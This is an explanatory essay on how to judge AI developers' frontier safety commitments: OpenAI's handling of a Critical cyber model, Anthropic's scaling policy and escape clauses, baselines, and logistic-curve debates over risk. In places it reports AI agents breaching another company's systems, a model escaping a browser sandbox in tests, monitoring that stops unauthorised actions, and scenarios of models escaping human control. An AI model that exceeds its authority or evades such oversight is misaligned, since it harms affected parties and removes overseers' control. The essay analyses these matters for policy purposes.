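# Judging developers' incremental safety commitments: improvement on current practice or distance from an ideal

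## Developers' safety commitments and two ways to judge them

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish commitments about how they will keep those models from causing catastrophes. Most of these commitments are incomplete. A developer may cover biological weapons but leave out manipulation, promise a safeguard only if its competitors adopt it too, or put off the hardest requirement to a later version of the policy. People usually assess a commitment by comparing it either with what would have happened without it or with what a safe regime would require. A commitment can lower risk substantially and still leave more than anyone ought to accept, so two people who agree on all the facts can disagree about whether it deserves praise.

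Developers make these commitments mainly in *frontier safety frameworks*, their published policies for finding, assessing and limiting catastrophic risks from their most capable ("frontier") models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that most frameworks concentrate on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and models that act with a high degree of autonomy. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared twelve frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found nine recurring elements. All twelve companies described measures against misuse of a released model. Eleven described how they would protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Nine set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and eight stated conditions under which they would stop developing a model.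 Only six companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, G42, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) had all nine elements, and having an element does not guarantee that it is strong.

### From capability test to safeguard

Most frameworks operate through *if-then commitments*, which are promises to have stated safeguards in place if a model reaches a stated capability. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) uses the term. Karnofsky's (2024) fuller wording includes a promise to delay deployment if necessary. The *capability threshold* is the level of dangerous ability at which the promise takes effect.

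OpenAI's handling of its model GPT-6 Astra in August and September 2026 is a recent example. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas of ability (biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research) and sets two thresholds in each, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model reaches Critical if, equipped with tools, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real-world systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. OpenAI promised to have safeguards against misuse in place before releasing a High model, and to "halt further development" for a Critical one until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

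On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that, after a few days of internal tests, the company could no longer rule out that Astra was at the Critical level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the results of further tests. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a second set from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did far better on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led tests, it attacked a hardened web browser, broke out of the browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the computer underneath. On 1 September, OpenAI declared that Astra had crossed the Critical threshold.

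By then the company had paused some training for two weeks, after an incident in which other OpenAI agents compromised the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. It also held back a large training run for future versions of Astra until 28 August while it raised the security requirements. It trained Astra to refuse more requests that try to trick a model into giving forbidden help (91.5% on OpenAI's own tests, against 59% for Sol). It added monitoring that can stop unauthorised actions by the model and confined advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers. OpenAI then judged that the *residual risk*, the risk that remains once safeguards are in place, was low enough under its framework, and released the model on 3 September with its *Safety overview* (2026).

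The "if" half of this commitment worked. OpenAI had fixed the wording of the threshold sixteen months earlier, so anyone could compare the reported test results with it. The "then" half was weaker. In 2025 OpenAI had left the Critical safeguards to be specified later, and it set out its requirements for a Critical model in the same post that declared Astra to be one. The company also decided for itself that it had met them. By 18 August it was already rewriting the framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

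Anthropic, a rival developer, sorted its safeguards into numbered tiers called *AI Safety Levels* (ASLs). *Activating ASL3 protections* describes ASL-2 as a baseline that includes training models to refuse dangerous weapons requests and defending the weights against opportunistic theft. ASL-3 has to hold against sophisticated non-state attackers. The higher tier applied when a model reached a threshold, or when Anthropic had not yet established that the model was far enough below it. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 in May 2025 as a precaution, before determining whether the model needed that tier.

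Anthropic's policy also had an *escape clause*, wording that lets a developer relax its safeguards if others go ahead without equivalent ones. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, trace how the clause broadened. The first version allowed loosening only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor on course to cause imminent global catastrophe. The second allowed it if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections.

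### Where the practice came from

The idea of a *responsible scaling policy* (RSP) took shape at ARC Evals, a team inside the Alignment Research Center that was about to become a separate organisation and is now called METR. "Scaling" means training ever larger models. The first such policy, Anthropic's, took effect on 19 September 2023, according to the company's version history (Anthropic, 2026). A week later, ARC Evals, which had been consulting with several parties on the idea, explained it in a post now listed as METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023).

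In a responsible scaling policy (RSP), a developer specifies what level of AI capability it can handle safely with its present protections, and when it would be too dangerous to go on deploying or scaling until those protections improve. ARC Evals wanted a good policy to cover limits, protections, early-warning tests, a readiness to pause, and ways for outsiders to check that the developer keeps its word. ARC Evals judged RSPs in both ways from the first week. It expected wide adoption of high-quality RSPs to reduce the risk of catastrophe significantly relative to "business as usual", but it also expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient to contain that risk.

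Other companies followed, slowly at first and then faster. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks, and four more joined later. The number that had done so more than doubled during 2025, according to MLex's *More companies publishing frontier AI safety frameworks, report shows* (2025). METR counted twelve in December 2025, which leaves eight of the twenty signatories without one, and Williams and Freund also counted twelve in March 2026. Companies wrote these frameworks voluntarily, but some laws now build on them, including California's SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) notes similar measures in New York and Illinois.

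The texts also change often. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's RSP, up to 3.4, including the February 2026 rewrite in which the company dropped its commitment to pause. Anyone who judges a framework therefore has to decide whether to judge its current version or how it has changed over time.

### The direction standard and the distance standard

The *direction standard* judges a commitment by whether, and by how much, it lowers risk compared with a stated *baseline*. The baseline may be the developer's policy of last year, what would have happened without the commitment, or the conduct of competitors, and the choice can change the judgment. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a panel of reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, found that Anthropic,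 OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause. That is a step backwards from the companies' own earlier policies, but it may not be one compared with a competitor that never promised to pause. A judge who uses the direction standard can condemn a policy as firmly as any other critic, despite the standard's reputation for leniency.

The *distance standard* judges a commitment by how far it falls short of a stated ideal regime or acceptable level of risk. The ideal can be stated as a *risk tolerance*, the highest level of risk a developer or society is prepared to accept, or as a list of what a sound framework would contain. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) concludes that companies have published fuller frameworks and that these have "weak teeth", since they sometimes lack quantitative thresholds, genuinely independent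 audits and clear decision authority. Calling the frameworks "fuller" compares them with earlier ones, so only the "weak teeth" criticism applies the distance standard.

The ideal can be within companies' reach. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores twelve companies' frameworks on the same criteria. A reviewer with such scores can also work out a *peer ceiling*, the score a company would get if it adopted its peers' best provision on each criterion. A company would find it hard to call these provisions impossible, because a competitor has already adopted each of them.

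Risk can also be measured in two ways. *Absolute risk* is the total risk that a model or an industry poses, whatever others do. *Marginal risk* is what one developer's model adds to the risk that already exists. A model that is only as dangerous as one already on the market may add very little risk, even if the total remains alarming. Its developer can then truthfully report a small marginal risk when the public wanted to know the absolute risk.

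These arguments often concern two kinds of commitment. A *partial measure* covers only some of the risks, models or safeguards that an ideal regime would cover. A *transitional measure* is one that the developer intends to keep only until a stronger one replaces it. A shortfall is easier to forgive in a transitional measure if the replacement comes, but readers can't tell from the commitment's text alone whether it will.

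Astra's delayed training, stronger refusals and restricted access count as gains if the baseline is a world without the Preparedness Framework. It is uncertain how much credit the framework deserves, because the Hugging Face incident would probably have led to some of the same precautions. Someone comparing Astra with an ideal will notice that it still failed to refuse 8.5% of the trick requests in OpenAI's own tests, although other filters back up its refusals, and that the framework lets OpenAI's leadership approve or reject its internal safety advisers' recommendations.

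### Christiano's two-sided verdict

Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center, applied both standards to Anthropic's first policy within weeks of its publication. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (October 2023), he called the policy "a significant step in the right direction" but saw "a long way to go" to an ideal RSP. He was not a neutral observer, since he had been refining the idea of RSPs and advocating for it.

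He liked that Anthropic had named concrete test results that would move it to ASL-3, and he put the chance that this threshold would trigger before an irreversible catastrophe at well over 90%. He also liked the stated security goal, under which non-state attackers would be unlikely to steal the model weights, and the rule that Anthropic's board had to approve a definition of ASL-4, the next tier up, before the company scaled past ASL-3. His criticisms were that the tests were "extremely rough and preliminary", that nobody had yet worked out suitable outside audits of Anthropic's security, and that the company could change the policy with its own board's approval and no effective independent oversight.

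Turning from Anthropic's policy to the best RSP he could imagine, Christiano thought that it might cut risk perhaps tenfold if well implemented. He still expected a lot of risk to remain, and thought that people could reasonably object to calling a private company "responsible" if it causes a 1% risk of extinction. If 1% remains after a tenfold cut, the risk beforehand was about 10%. A reduction from 10% to 1% would be an enormous success by the direction standard, but by the distance standard it fails any risk tolerance below 1%, and few people would knowingly set theirs higher for extinction. Christiano therefore suspected that "responsible scaling policy" might be the wrong name, because it could give a false sense of security.

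Christiano offered his tenfold figure as a guess. A commenter on the same post called it "wild" because much of the variation in how AI turns out comes from how difficult the underlying problem is. If the problem is easy, there may be little risk for a policy to remove, and if it is very hard, even a good policy may not remove much. The favourable part of Christiano's verdict therefore depends on an estimate that people who know the field dispute, but the unfavourable part would hold even if the estimate were right.

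He thought both that an immediate pause would be the safest course in an ideal world and that a company could defensibly continue if it had a good enough plan for detecting and reacting to rising risk. He welcomed criticism of how RSPs fail to manage risk, but asked critics to remember that having one is much better than having none. He did not regard voluntary policies as a substitute for regulation. Others that autumn took clearer sides. The forum page *Responsible Scaling Policies*, edited by elifland (2023), lists posts titled "RSPs are pauses done right" and "Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong".

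### What depends on the choice

The choice of standard affects decisions people must make before all the facts are in. Late in 2026, Anthropic postponed training its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that no incident forced the delay, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, considered six weeks substantial in an industry where leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

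A journalist or campaigner has to decide whether to praise the six-week delay. Praise may encourage the next delay, but it may also persuade the public that six weeks is roughly what the danger calls for. A competitor has to decide whether to copy the step, and that decision is easier if the step is compared with doing nothing than if critics will call six weeks inadequate anyway. A legislator has to decide whether to require every company to do what the most careful one already does, or to demand something that no company has yet done. Amodei took a position on the legislator's question in the post that announced the delay. He called for a law that would require companies to assess the risks before they start training, and would let regulators block a model's release, or even its use inside the company, if they found the risk unacceptable.

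## Measuring improvement and shortfall in terms of risk

Each standard comes down to a subtraction. Let R0 be the risk of catastrophe at the baseline, R1 the risk with the commitment in force, and R* the highest acceptable risk. Then:

improvement = R0 − R1

shortfall = R1 − R*

A commitment is better under the direction standard if it makes a larger improvement, and better under the distance standard if it leaves a smaller shortfall. People disagree about what should count as the baseline, but we can assume for now that they have agreed on one.

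Suppose a developer's models carry a 10% risk of catastrophe, and society is prepared to accept 0.1%. Tightening security would reduce the risk to 8%, testing models for longer before release would reduce it to 7%, and doing both would reduce it to 6% (their effects overlap a little). These options improve on the baseline by 2, 3 and 4 percentage points, and fall short of the acceptable level by 7.9, 6.9 and 5.9 points. Improvement and shortfall rank the options in the same order because R0 and R* are fixed, so a lower R1 always means more improvement and less shortfall. The two always add up to R0 − R*, which is 9.9 points here.

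So a campaigner who would accept one chance in a million and an executive who would accept 1% should recommend the same option to this developer, as long as they agree about R1 and ignore the cost. They may disagree once an option reaches a level of risk that one of them accepts. Someone who treats every risk below 0.1% as good enough has no reason to prefer 0.01% to 0.05%, although reaching 0.01% is a larger improvement.

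### Developers with different starting points

The two standards can give opposite rankings when developers start from different baselines. Suppose developer A cuts its risk from 10% to 6% while developer B cuts its risk from 3% to 2.5%, and the acceptable level is 0.1% for both. Developer A ranks higher on improvement even though its remaining risk is further from the acceptable level.

| Developer | R0 | R1 | Improvement | Shortfall |
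|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 6% | 4 points | 5.9 points |
| B | 3% | 2.5% | 0.5 points | 2.4 points |

A has made the larger improvement, and B has the smaller shortfall. Which of these facts matters depends on the decision. A foundation that can pay for only one of the steps should pay for A's, which removes eight times as much risk. A government choosing a supplier should choose B, whose models are less than half as dangerous as A's, even after A's improvement. A prize for the greatest improvement would go to A, although its models are still more dangerous. B could not have matched A's four-point reduction because it started with only three points of risk.

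Some people prefer to compare proportions. A has removed 40% of its risk and B about 17%, so A has still improved more, but the two methods can rank developers differently. If B went on to reduce its risk from 2.5% to 1%, the cut would be 1.5 points, well below A's four, but it would remove 60% of B's remaining risk.

Neither company has done enough, since A's remaining risk is 60 times the acceptable level and B's is 25 times. The size of an improvement doesn't show whether a developer has done enough, because a four-percentage-point cut could take one developer from 10% to 6% and another from 4.05% to 0.05%, and only the second developer's remaining risk would be acceptable.

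The public also faces the risks from both developers at once. If those risks are independent, the chance that at least one developer causes a catastrophe was 12.7% before either acted (1 − 0.90 × 0.97) and is about 8.4% now that both have. If B alone then cut its risk to 0.1%, the combined risk would still be about 6.1%, nearly all of it from A. A company can therefore fully meet a demanding standard without making the public much safer, if most of the risk comes from another developer.

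### How risk responds to effort

A developer influences R1 indirectly, by choosing how many people to assign to safety work, how long to delay a release or how many customers to turn away. Nobody knows exactly how the risk depends on that effort. The simplest guess is a straight line, where each unit of effort adds the same amount to the chance of a safe outcome, however much came before it. If one unit adds five percentage points, ten units add fifty, and a developer that stops halfway gets half the benefit.

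A *logistic curve* has the shape of a stretched S, so the worth of a step depends on where it starts:

P(safe) = 1/(1 + e^−x)

Here P(safe) is the probability of avoiding a catastrophe, e is a constant of about 2.718, and x is a score for how favourable the situation is, which rises with effort. Moving x from −5 to −4 raises the chance of safety from about 0.7% to 1.8%, a gain of roughly one percentage point. Moving it from −0.5 to 0.5 raises the chance from about 38% to 62%, more than twenty times the gain for the same effort. The gains shrink again near the top, where moving x from 4 to 5 raises the chance from 98.2% to 99.3%.

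Rearranging the formula gives P/(1 − P) = e^x, where the left side is the odds of safety against catastrophe. The score x is therefore the natural logarithm of those odds, or *log-odds*, and adding one to x multiplies the odds by about 2.7, whatever their starting value.

The two standards lead to different judgments on the flat stretch at the top of the curve. With x at 4, the remaining risk is 1.8%, eighteen times an acceptable level of 0.1%. Reaching that level means raising x to about 6.9, which takes nearly three more units of effort for 1.7 points of improvement. Someone who counts percentage points gained might consider that too little improvement for the effort, while a defender of the limit would consider the effort still necessary. Developer A has covered 40% of the way from its baseline to the acceptable level in percentage points, but only 12% in log-odds.

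### MIRI's case for the logistic curve

The best-known defence of the logistic picture is *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017), a dialogue from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) by its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky. MIRI is a nonprofit that spent about two decades on technical research into making smarter-than-human AI safe. In the dialogue, an investor named Amber asks Coral, a computer security expert, to help a startup whose drones will buy and sell goods on their own in countries with poor markets. The startup's head, Mr Topaz, plans to think about security once the prototype works.

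Amber argues that raising the chance of a secure system from 0% to 10% would be very valuable. Coral answers that effort multiplies the odds rather than adding percentage points. If the odds against success start at 1,000,000 to 1, tactful advice might improve them fivefold, to 200,000 to 1, but the chance of success would still round to 0.0%. She would think it sensible to look for improvements in a project that started with a 15% chance of success. The same fivefold improvement would raise that chance to about 47%.

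Coral puts the drones so low on the curve mainly because of Mr Topaz. When Amber worried that somebody might fool the drones into handing out money, he replied that of course the company wouldn't program them to give it to just anyone. Coral concludes that he lacks even ordinary suspicion about how his system might fail, and she thinks that nobody like that can make a system secure. She also thinks that nobody can add security to a finished system. An attacker needs only one weak part, so every part the attacker can reach has to hold. If a system is safe only when ten independent parts all hold, and each has a 50% chance of holding, the system has a 0.1% chance of being safe. Raising one part's chance to 90% brings the system's chance to just under 0.2%, whereas raising all ten brings it to 35%. Amber suggests appointing a special adviser on robustness, but Coral expects that to fail too,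 because an outsider with little influence would have to win an argument over every inconvenient precaution.

On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky proposed measuring progress in log-odds, in a post that announced "death with dignity" as MIRI's new strategy. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, calls the announcement ostensibly an April Fool's joke, but the log-odds idea was serious. Yudkowsky thought humanity's chance of surviving AI was close to zero, and people who believe that find it hard to keep going if they judge their work by whether it makes survival likely. *MIRI's Death with Dignity but in 80 seconds* describes his solution as a change of goal, from having humanity survive the century to raising the log-odds of survival through one's own actions. On this scale, doubling the odds counts the same whether the chance of survival rises from 0.001% to 0.002%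 or from 33% to 50%.

Measuring in log-odds changes how progress feels more than what anyone ought to do. Anything that raises the log-odds of survival also raises its probability, so the two measures rank projects in the same order for a world with a single starting point. They differ in how large each step appears. Moving from −5 to −4 counts the same in log-odds as moving from −0.5 to 0.5, although the second move saves more than twenty times as many lives in expectation. The reply *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs* took the log-odds goal as given and objected only to the "dying with dignity" mindset, which its writer found demotivating, while granting that other people might respond differently.

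MIRI (2025) told donors that it had since moved from technical research to raising the alarm about the race to superintelligence. It argues in *The Problem* that human extinction is the default outcome unless governments step in to halt development. Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, made the same case in their September 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In his *Book Review* (2025), the blogger Scott Alexander, who counts himself among the incrementalists, guessed that MIRI puts the probability of AI wiping out humanity at around 95% to 99%. By his account, MIRI believes that any plausible gains in company responsibility, regulation or research are orders of magnitude too weak, like wearing a hard hat against an asteroid.

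Not everyone at MIRI has been that pessimistic. Five of its researchers answered a survey about a year before the 2022 post and put the chance of failure at 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%. On the logistic curve, one unit of effort raises the chance of success from 34% to about 58% under the most optimistic of these estimates, and from 2% to about 5% under the most pessimistic. Colleagues could therefore accept the same curve and still value the same unit of effort very differently.

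### Karnofsky's and MacAskill's case for small steps

Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR on the first RSP proposals and later led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy, answered Yudkowsky in *Success without dignity* (2023). He disputed where Yudkowsky placed humanity on the curve. "We aren't stuck at the bottom", he wrote, and he concluded that every bit of improvement helps. He put the chance of avoiding an AI takeover at more than 10% even if the groups working on the danger grow no larger or more influential and have no surprising insights.

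Karnofsky's reason was that the difficulty of the problem is unknown. Getting AI systems of roughly human ability to pursue the goals their makers intend might be very hard, or it might be easy. If it is easy, modest precautions could be enough, such as training some AI systems to find the dangers in others. Safe systems might then outnumber unsafe ones and help people control them. Karnofsky considered several objections, including the worry that AI could surpass its supervisors too quickly for any of this to work. He found each plausible but less than 50% likely to be right. He also conceded that many readers would find his picture vague and wishful.

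Karnofsky compared society's handling of AI to a bed net with gaping holes, which can still keep someone from getting malaria. The comparison helps to explain why he and Coral value partial measures differently. Mosquitoes don't search for holes, so fewer get in when half the holes are mended. If each imperfect defence stops half of the remaining threats, one halves the risk and three cut it to an eighth. Coral, by contrast, assumes an attacker who looks for whatever hole is left. A partial commitment therefore does more against accidents and clumsy misuse than against a skilled spy or an AI system searching for a way round its safeguards.

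By 2026 Karnofsky had gone further and rejected the logistic picture itself. He did not believe that disaster was almost certain unless the world adopted far better safety measures than anyone was on track for. He wanted companies to reduce risk as much as they could for a given cost to their business, and this view also shaped his support for Anthropic's revision that year.

The philosopher Will MacAskill holds a similar position. In the discussion of *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he put the risk of an AI takeover in a range such as 1% to 40% and called for "everything and the kitchen sink", meaning that many technical and political measures each help a little, many are easy, and people should be pushing on most of them now. MIRI's defenders said they consider present work insufficient, not irrelevant. MacAskill asked how anyone could be so confident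 of that, since present work may include help from future AI systems and extra time won along the way. He saw no case that only a global moratorium makes a meaningful difference, even in expectation. Another critic, in *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, also found takeover plausible but rejected Yudkowsky's argument that it is more than 98% likely.

### What the logistic curve implies for small steps

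The logistic formula gives the value of one unit of effort from each of these starting points. The comparison is only rough because the estimates rest on different assumptions. Karnofsky's, for instance, is a minimum for a future with little extra effort.

| Starting chance of safety | Source of the figure | After one unit of effort | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Alexander on MIRI, high end of the risk | 2.7% | 1.7 points |
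| 5% | Alexander on MIRI, low end of the risk | 12.5% | 7.5 points |
| 10% | Karnofsky's minimum | 23.2% | 13.2 points |
| 60% | MacAskill, high end of the risk | 80.3% | 20.3 points |
| 99% | MacAskill, low end of the risk | 99.6% | 0.6 points |

A unit of effort reduces risk more when the risk of disaster is 99% than when it is 1%, because at 1% hardly any risk is left to remove. At 95%, a unit would reduce risk by 7.5 points, an enormous gain by any ordinary measure of public safety. A pessimist therefore can't dismiss small steps based on the curve alone. MIRI's conclusion also needs the premise, which Alexander attributes to it, that achievable steps are far smaller than one unit. Starting from a 5% chance of safety, a step of 0.01 units would add about a twentieth of a percentage point. Even in the middle of the curve, where steps add the most, it would add only a quarter of a point.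 MIRI and its critics therefore need to settle both where the world is on the curve and how far a given measure would move it.

A commenter in the discussion with MacAskill asked how his small measures were supposed to add up. If there were twenty of them, and each independently improved the odds of safety by a fifth, together they would multiply the odds by about 38. That would raise a 1% chance of safety to 28% and a 60% chance to about 98%, but it would raise Coral's million-to-one chance to only 0.004%. The "kitchen sink" plan of combining many small measures is therefore reasonable across most of the range that people in this debate defend, but hopeless at the pessimistic extreme. Even the 98% chance of safety leaves a risk of about 1.7%, which is seventeen times the acceptable level in the earlier examples.

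The order of the steps also matters. On the logistic curve, raising x from −5 to 5 takes the chance of safety from under 1% to over 99%, but the first three units add only about 11 points and the next four add 76. Someone who judged each step separately would find the early ones disappointing and might give up, although nobody can reach the steep part of the curve without them. On a straight line, every unit would add just under 10 points. Someone who thinks the relationship is logistic should therefore care a good deal about whether a modest commitment leads to stronger ones, while someone who thinks it is linear can value that commitment even if nothing follows.

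The two pictures differ less when the difficulty of the problem is uncertain. Suppose that the logistic curve is correct but nobody knows how hard the problem is, so that x is equally likely to be any whole number from −5 to 5. One unit of effort then helps a lot in some cases and hardly at all in others, and on average it adds 9.0 points. The next unit adds 8.9 and the one after that 8.7, so the average curve is nearly straight over this range. Someone who accepts Yudkowsky's formula can therefore reasonably share Karnofsky's attitude to small steps, provided that they are as unsure of the difficulty as Karnofsky was in 2023. Yudkowsky's view of small steps depends at least as much on his confidence that the problem is hard as on the shape of the curve.

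### Why nobody can fill in the formulas

The numbers here are illustrative, because nobody can measure R1 well. Insurers estimate the risk of a house fire by counting fires, but there are no past AI catastrophes of this kind to count. Developers can test what a model can do and how often its safeguards fail. To turn the results into a probability of catastrophe, they must guess who would try to misuse the model, whether those people would succeed, and how the model would behave in situations that no test has reproduced.

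Anthropic's experience with its ASL-3 safeguards shows how wide the gap can be. The company adopted them because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, Karnofsky wrote that Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, even after considerable effort that included a well-funded randomised trial.

Some judgments don't require a good estimate of R1. If a developer makes its filters harder to evade and changes nothing else, it has probably lowered its risk, even if nobody knows by how much. And if the lowest credible estimate of R1 is still above R*, there is a shortfall. Other judgments require more precise estimates than people have. Someone who can only place B's risk between 1% and 5% can't detect a half-point improvement, or tell how much of A's and B's progress is due to either company's commitments.

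## Choosing the baseline: less risk than what?

A company can truthfully call the same policy a step forward or a step back, depending on what it compares the policy with. Most mature safety-critical industries judge a system against fixed criteria and a stable baseline, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), but AI developers have no shared baseline. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) point out in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that a developer may compare its model with human performance, the models of 2023, its own previous model or a competitor's.

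Someone who judges a commitment has four main baselines to choose from: the developer's previous policy, what the developer would have done without the commitment, what its competitors do, and a world in which nobody builds the model.

### One commitment against four baselines

Suppose a developer tightens its safety policy every year while its models become more capable. Suppose also that, without safeguards, its model's chance of causing a catastrophe would be 1 in 1,000 in the first year, 2 in 1,000 in the second and 4 in 1,000 in the third.

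| Year | Risk before safeguards | Share removed | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 25% | 0.75 |
| 2 | 2 | 50% | 1.0 |
| 3 | 4 | 60% | 1.6 |

Each policy lets through a smaller share of the risk than the one before it, yet the residual risk more than doubles in two years. When the risk before safeguards doubles, the share that gets through has to halve to keep the residual risk constant. This developer let 75% through in the first year, so it needed to let through no more than 37.5% in the second and 18.75% in the third, but it let through 50% and 40%.

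OpenAI's figures for Astra show why a better safeguard doesn't necessarily make a model safer. Astra failed to refuse about a fifth as many trick requests as GPT-5.6 Sol did. If refusals were the only safeguard, Astra would be safer than Sol only if its greater abilities made it less than about five times as dangerous without that safeguard. A refusal test doesn't measure how much danger those abilities add.

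The third-year policy in the example leaves 1.6 units of risk. To compare it with other baselines, suppose that the developer would have removed 55% of the risk even without a published commitment, and that two competitors with equally capable models remove 30% and 70%.

| Baseline | Risk at the baseline | Risk under the third-year policy |
|---|---|---|
| Second-year policy, applied to the third-year model | 2.0 | 0.4 lower |
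| Actual risk in the second year | 1.0 | 0.6 higher |
| No commitment | 1.8 | 0.2 lower |
| Lax competitor | 2.8 | 1.2 lower |
| Strict competitor | 1.2 | 0.4 higher |
| Model not built | 0 | 1.6 higher |

"Better than last year" can refer to either of the top two rows. Applying both policies to the same model shows whether the developer wrote a better policy. The public is safer only if the actual risk fell from one year to the next, and in this example it didn't. A company that reports progress over its previous policy will naturally prefer to hold the model constant.

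The "no commitment" baseline comes closest to measuring what a promise achieves, but nobody can observe it. Customers, new laws or a recent accident might have produced most of the same safeguards anyway. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic says it expects its published safety goals to act as a "forcing function" for work that would otherwise have trouble getting priority and staff. If the company is right, the goals deserve credit by this baseline even though they aren't binding. This baseline can also soften a criticism. Williams and Freund worried less than others when Anthropic dropped its pause commitment, partly because they had never thought the company was likely to pause.

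If the baseline is a competitor, the verdict depends on which competitor is chosen. The GAMAB principle in European transport regulation, from the French for "globally at least as good", requires a new system to be at least as safe as the existing state of the art. A developer that compares itself with its most careless competitor uses a much easier test.

If the baseline is a world without the model, safeguards can reduce the harm the model adds, but on their own they can't make the model an improvement. It could still lower risk in other ways, such as by helping defenders. The added harm also depends on what else is available. If three quarters of the people who would misuse the model could do equally well with a competitor's, it adds 0.4 units instead of 1.6.

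### Fixed and moving baselines

"The model is not built" can therefore describe two worlds. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* defines a *pre-AI* baseline as a world without modern AI, such as one with only the technology of 2023, and a *post-AI* baseline as one that includes the most dangerous models already on the market. The paper finds that developers do not consistently specify which baseline they use.

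A pre-AI baseline stays fixed. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) shows how an analyst can estimate one for misuse. The analyst first uses historical frequencies, incident reports and expert judgment to estimate how likely an attack is without language models, and then estimates how much their use adds. The method doesn't carry over neatly to loss of control, because that risk doesn't exist without AI and so all of it is additional.

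A post-AI baseline rises with every dangerous release. If the riskiest model on the market carries 1 unit of risk and a new model carries 1.1, the new model's developer can report an increase of 0.1. The next developer starts from 1.1. After ten such releases, the riskiest model carries 2 units, but no developer has reported an increase of more than 0.1. A developer can also shrink its reported increase by releasing models more often, in smaller steps.

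Several papers object to moving baselines for this reason. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) finds it useful to compare a model with standard tools such as internet searches, but rejects comparing it with all other available models, because models with poor safeguards are already widespread and developers could come to accept progressively more dangerous ones. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) finds that most frameworks compare new models with current AI, and warns that this can gradually make intolerable risks seem normal.

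Anthropic uses both kinds of baseline. A model crosses its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons if a well-resourced team could use the model to do work that would otherwise require one of a few hundred leading specialists. Anthropic defines "otherwise" as in a world with only the best AI models of 2023, so a competitor's release can't change the threshold. But when Anthropic decides whether to go ahead with a model that has crossed a threshold, it may consider the risks that other companies' current models pose.

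### How five developers can each add almost nothing

Suppose five developers offer equally capable models with equally weak safeguards, and there is a 10% chance that somebody will use one of these models to cause a catastrophe. If one developer withdrew its model, about a fifth of the potential attackers would lose the model they would have used. Most of these attackers would switch to another model, but if one in twenty gave up instead, the withdrawal would reduce the risk by 10% × 1/5 × 1/20, or 0.1 percentage points.

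The other four developers can make the same calculation, so each of the five can truthfully report a marginal risk of 0.1 percentage points. Their reports add up to 0.5 points, but the total risk is 10%, all of which would disappear if all five withdrew their models. The remaining 9.5 points appear in nobody's report because no developer could remove them alone.

Courts have faced this problem before. Williams and colleagues describe a worker employed at five asbestos mines over a career, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each owner could argue that the worker would have become ill anyway. In some jurisdictions, courts would still hold every owner liable for failing to protect the worker.

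The argument works only if the models can substitute for one another. Suppose instead that each of the five has an independent 2% chance of escaping human control and causing a catastrophe. The total risk is then about 9.6% (1 − 0.98⁵). Withdrawing one model lowers it to about 7.8%, so each developer's marginal risk is about 1.8 points, nearly the full 2%. Loss of control could be worse if several escaped systems amplified each other's harmful behaviour. But if all five models share the same flaw, they may fail together, and withdrawing one would reduce the risk by less.

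### Escape clauses and competitor clauses

These calculations matter because several developers have written competitors' conduct into their policies. Anthropic promised to use its original escape clause for extreme emergencies only in consultation with government authorities. It could use the broader clause of October 2024 if a competitor reached or neared a threshold with weaker protections and so put the world at serious risk. Anthropic reasoned that "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". In exchange, it promised to acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own systems, and to invest significantly in persuading the US government to act.

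As Williams and Freund explain, before the rewrite of February 2026 Anthropic started from a high level of future protection and could lower it if competitors didn't keep up. It now starts from a lower level and promises to raise it if competitors do the same or if Anthropic has a clear lead.

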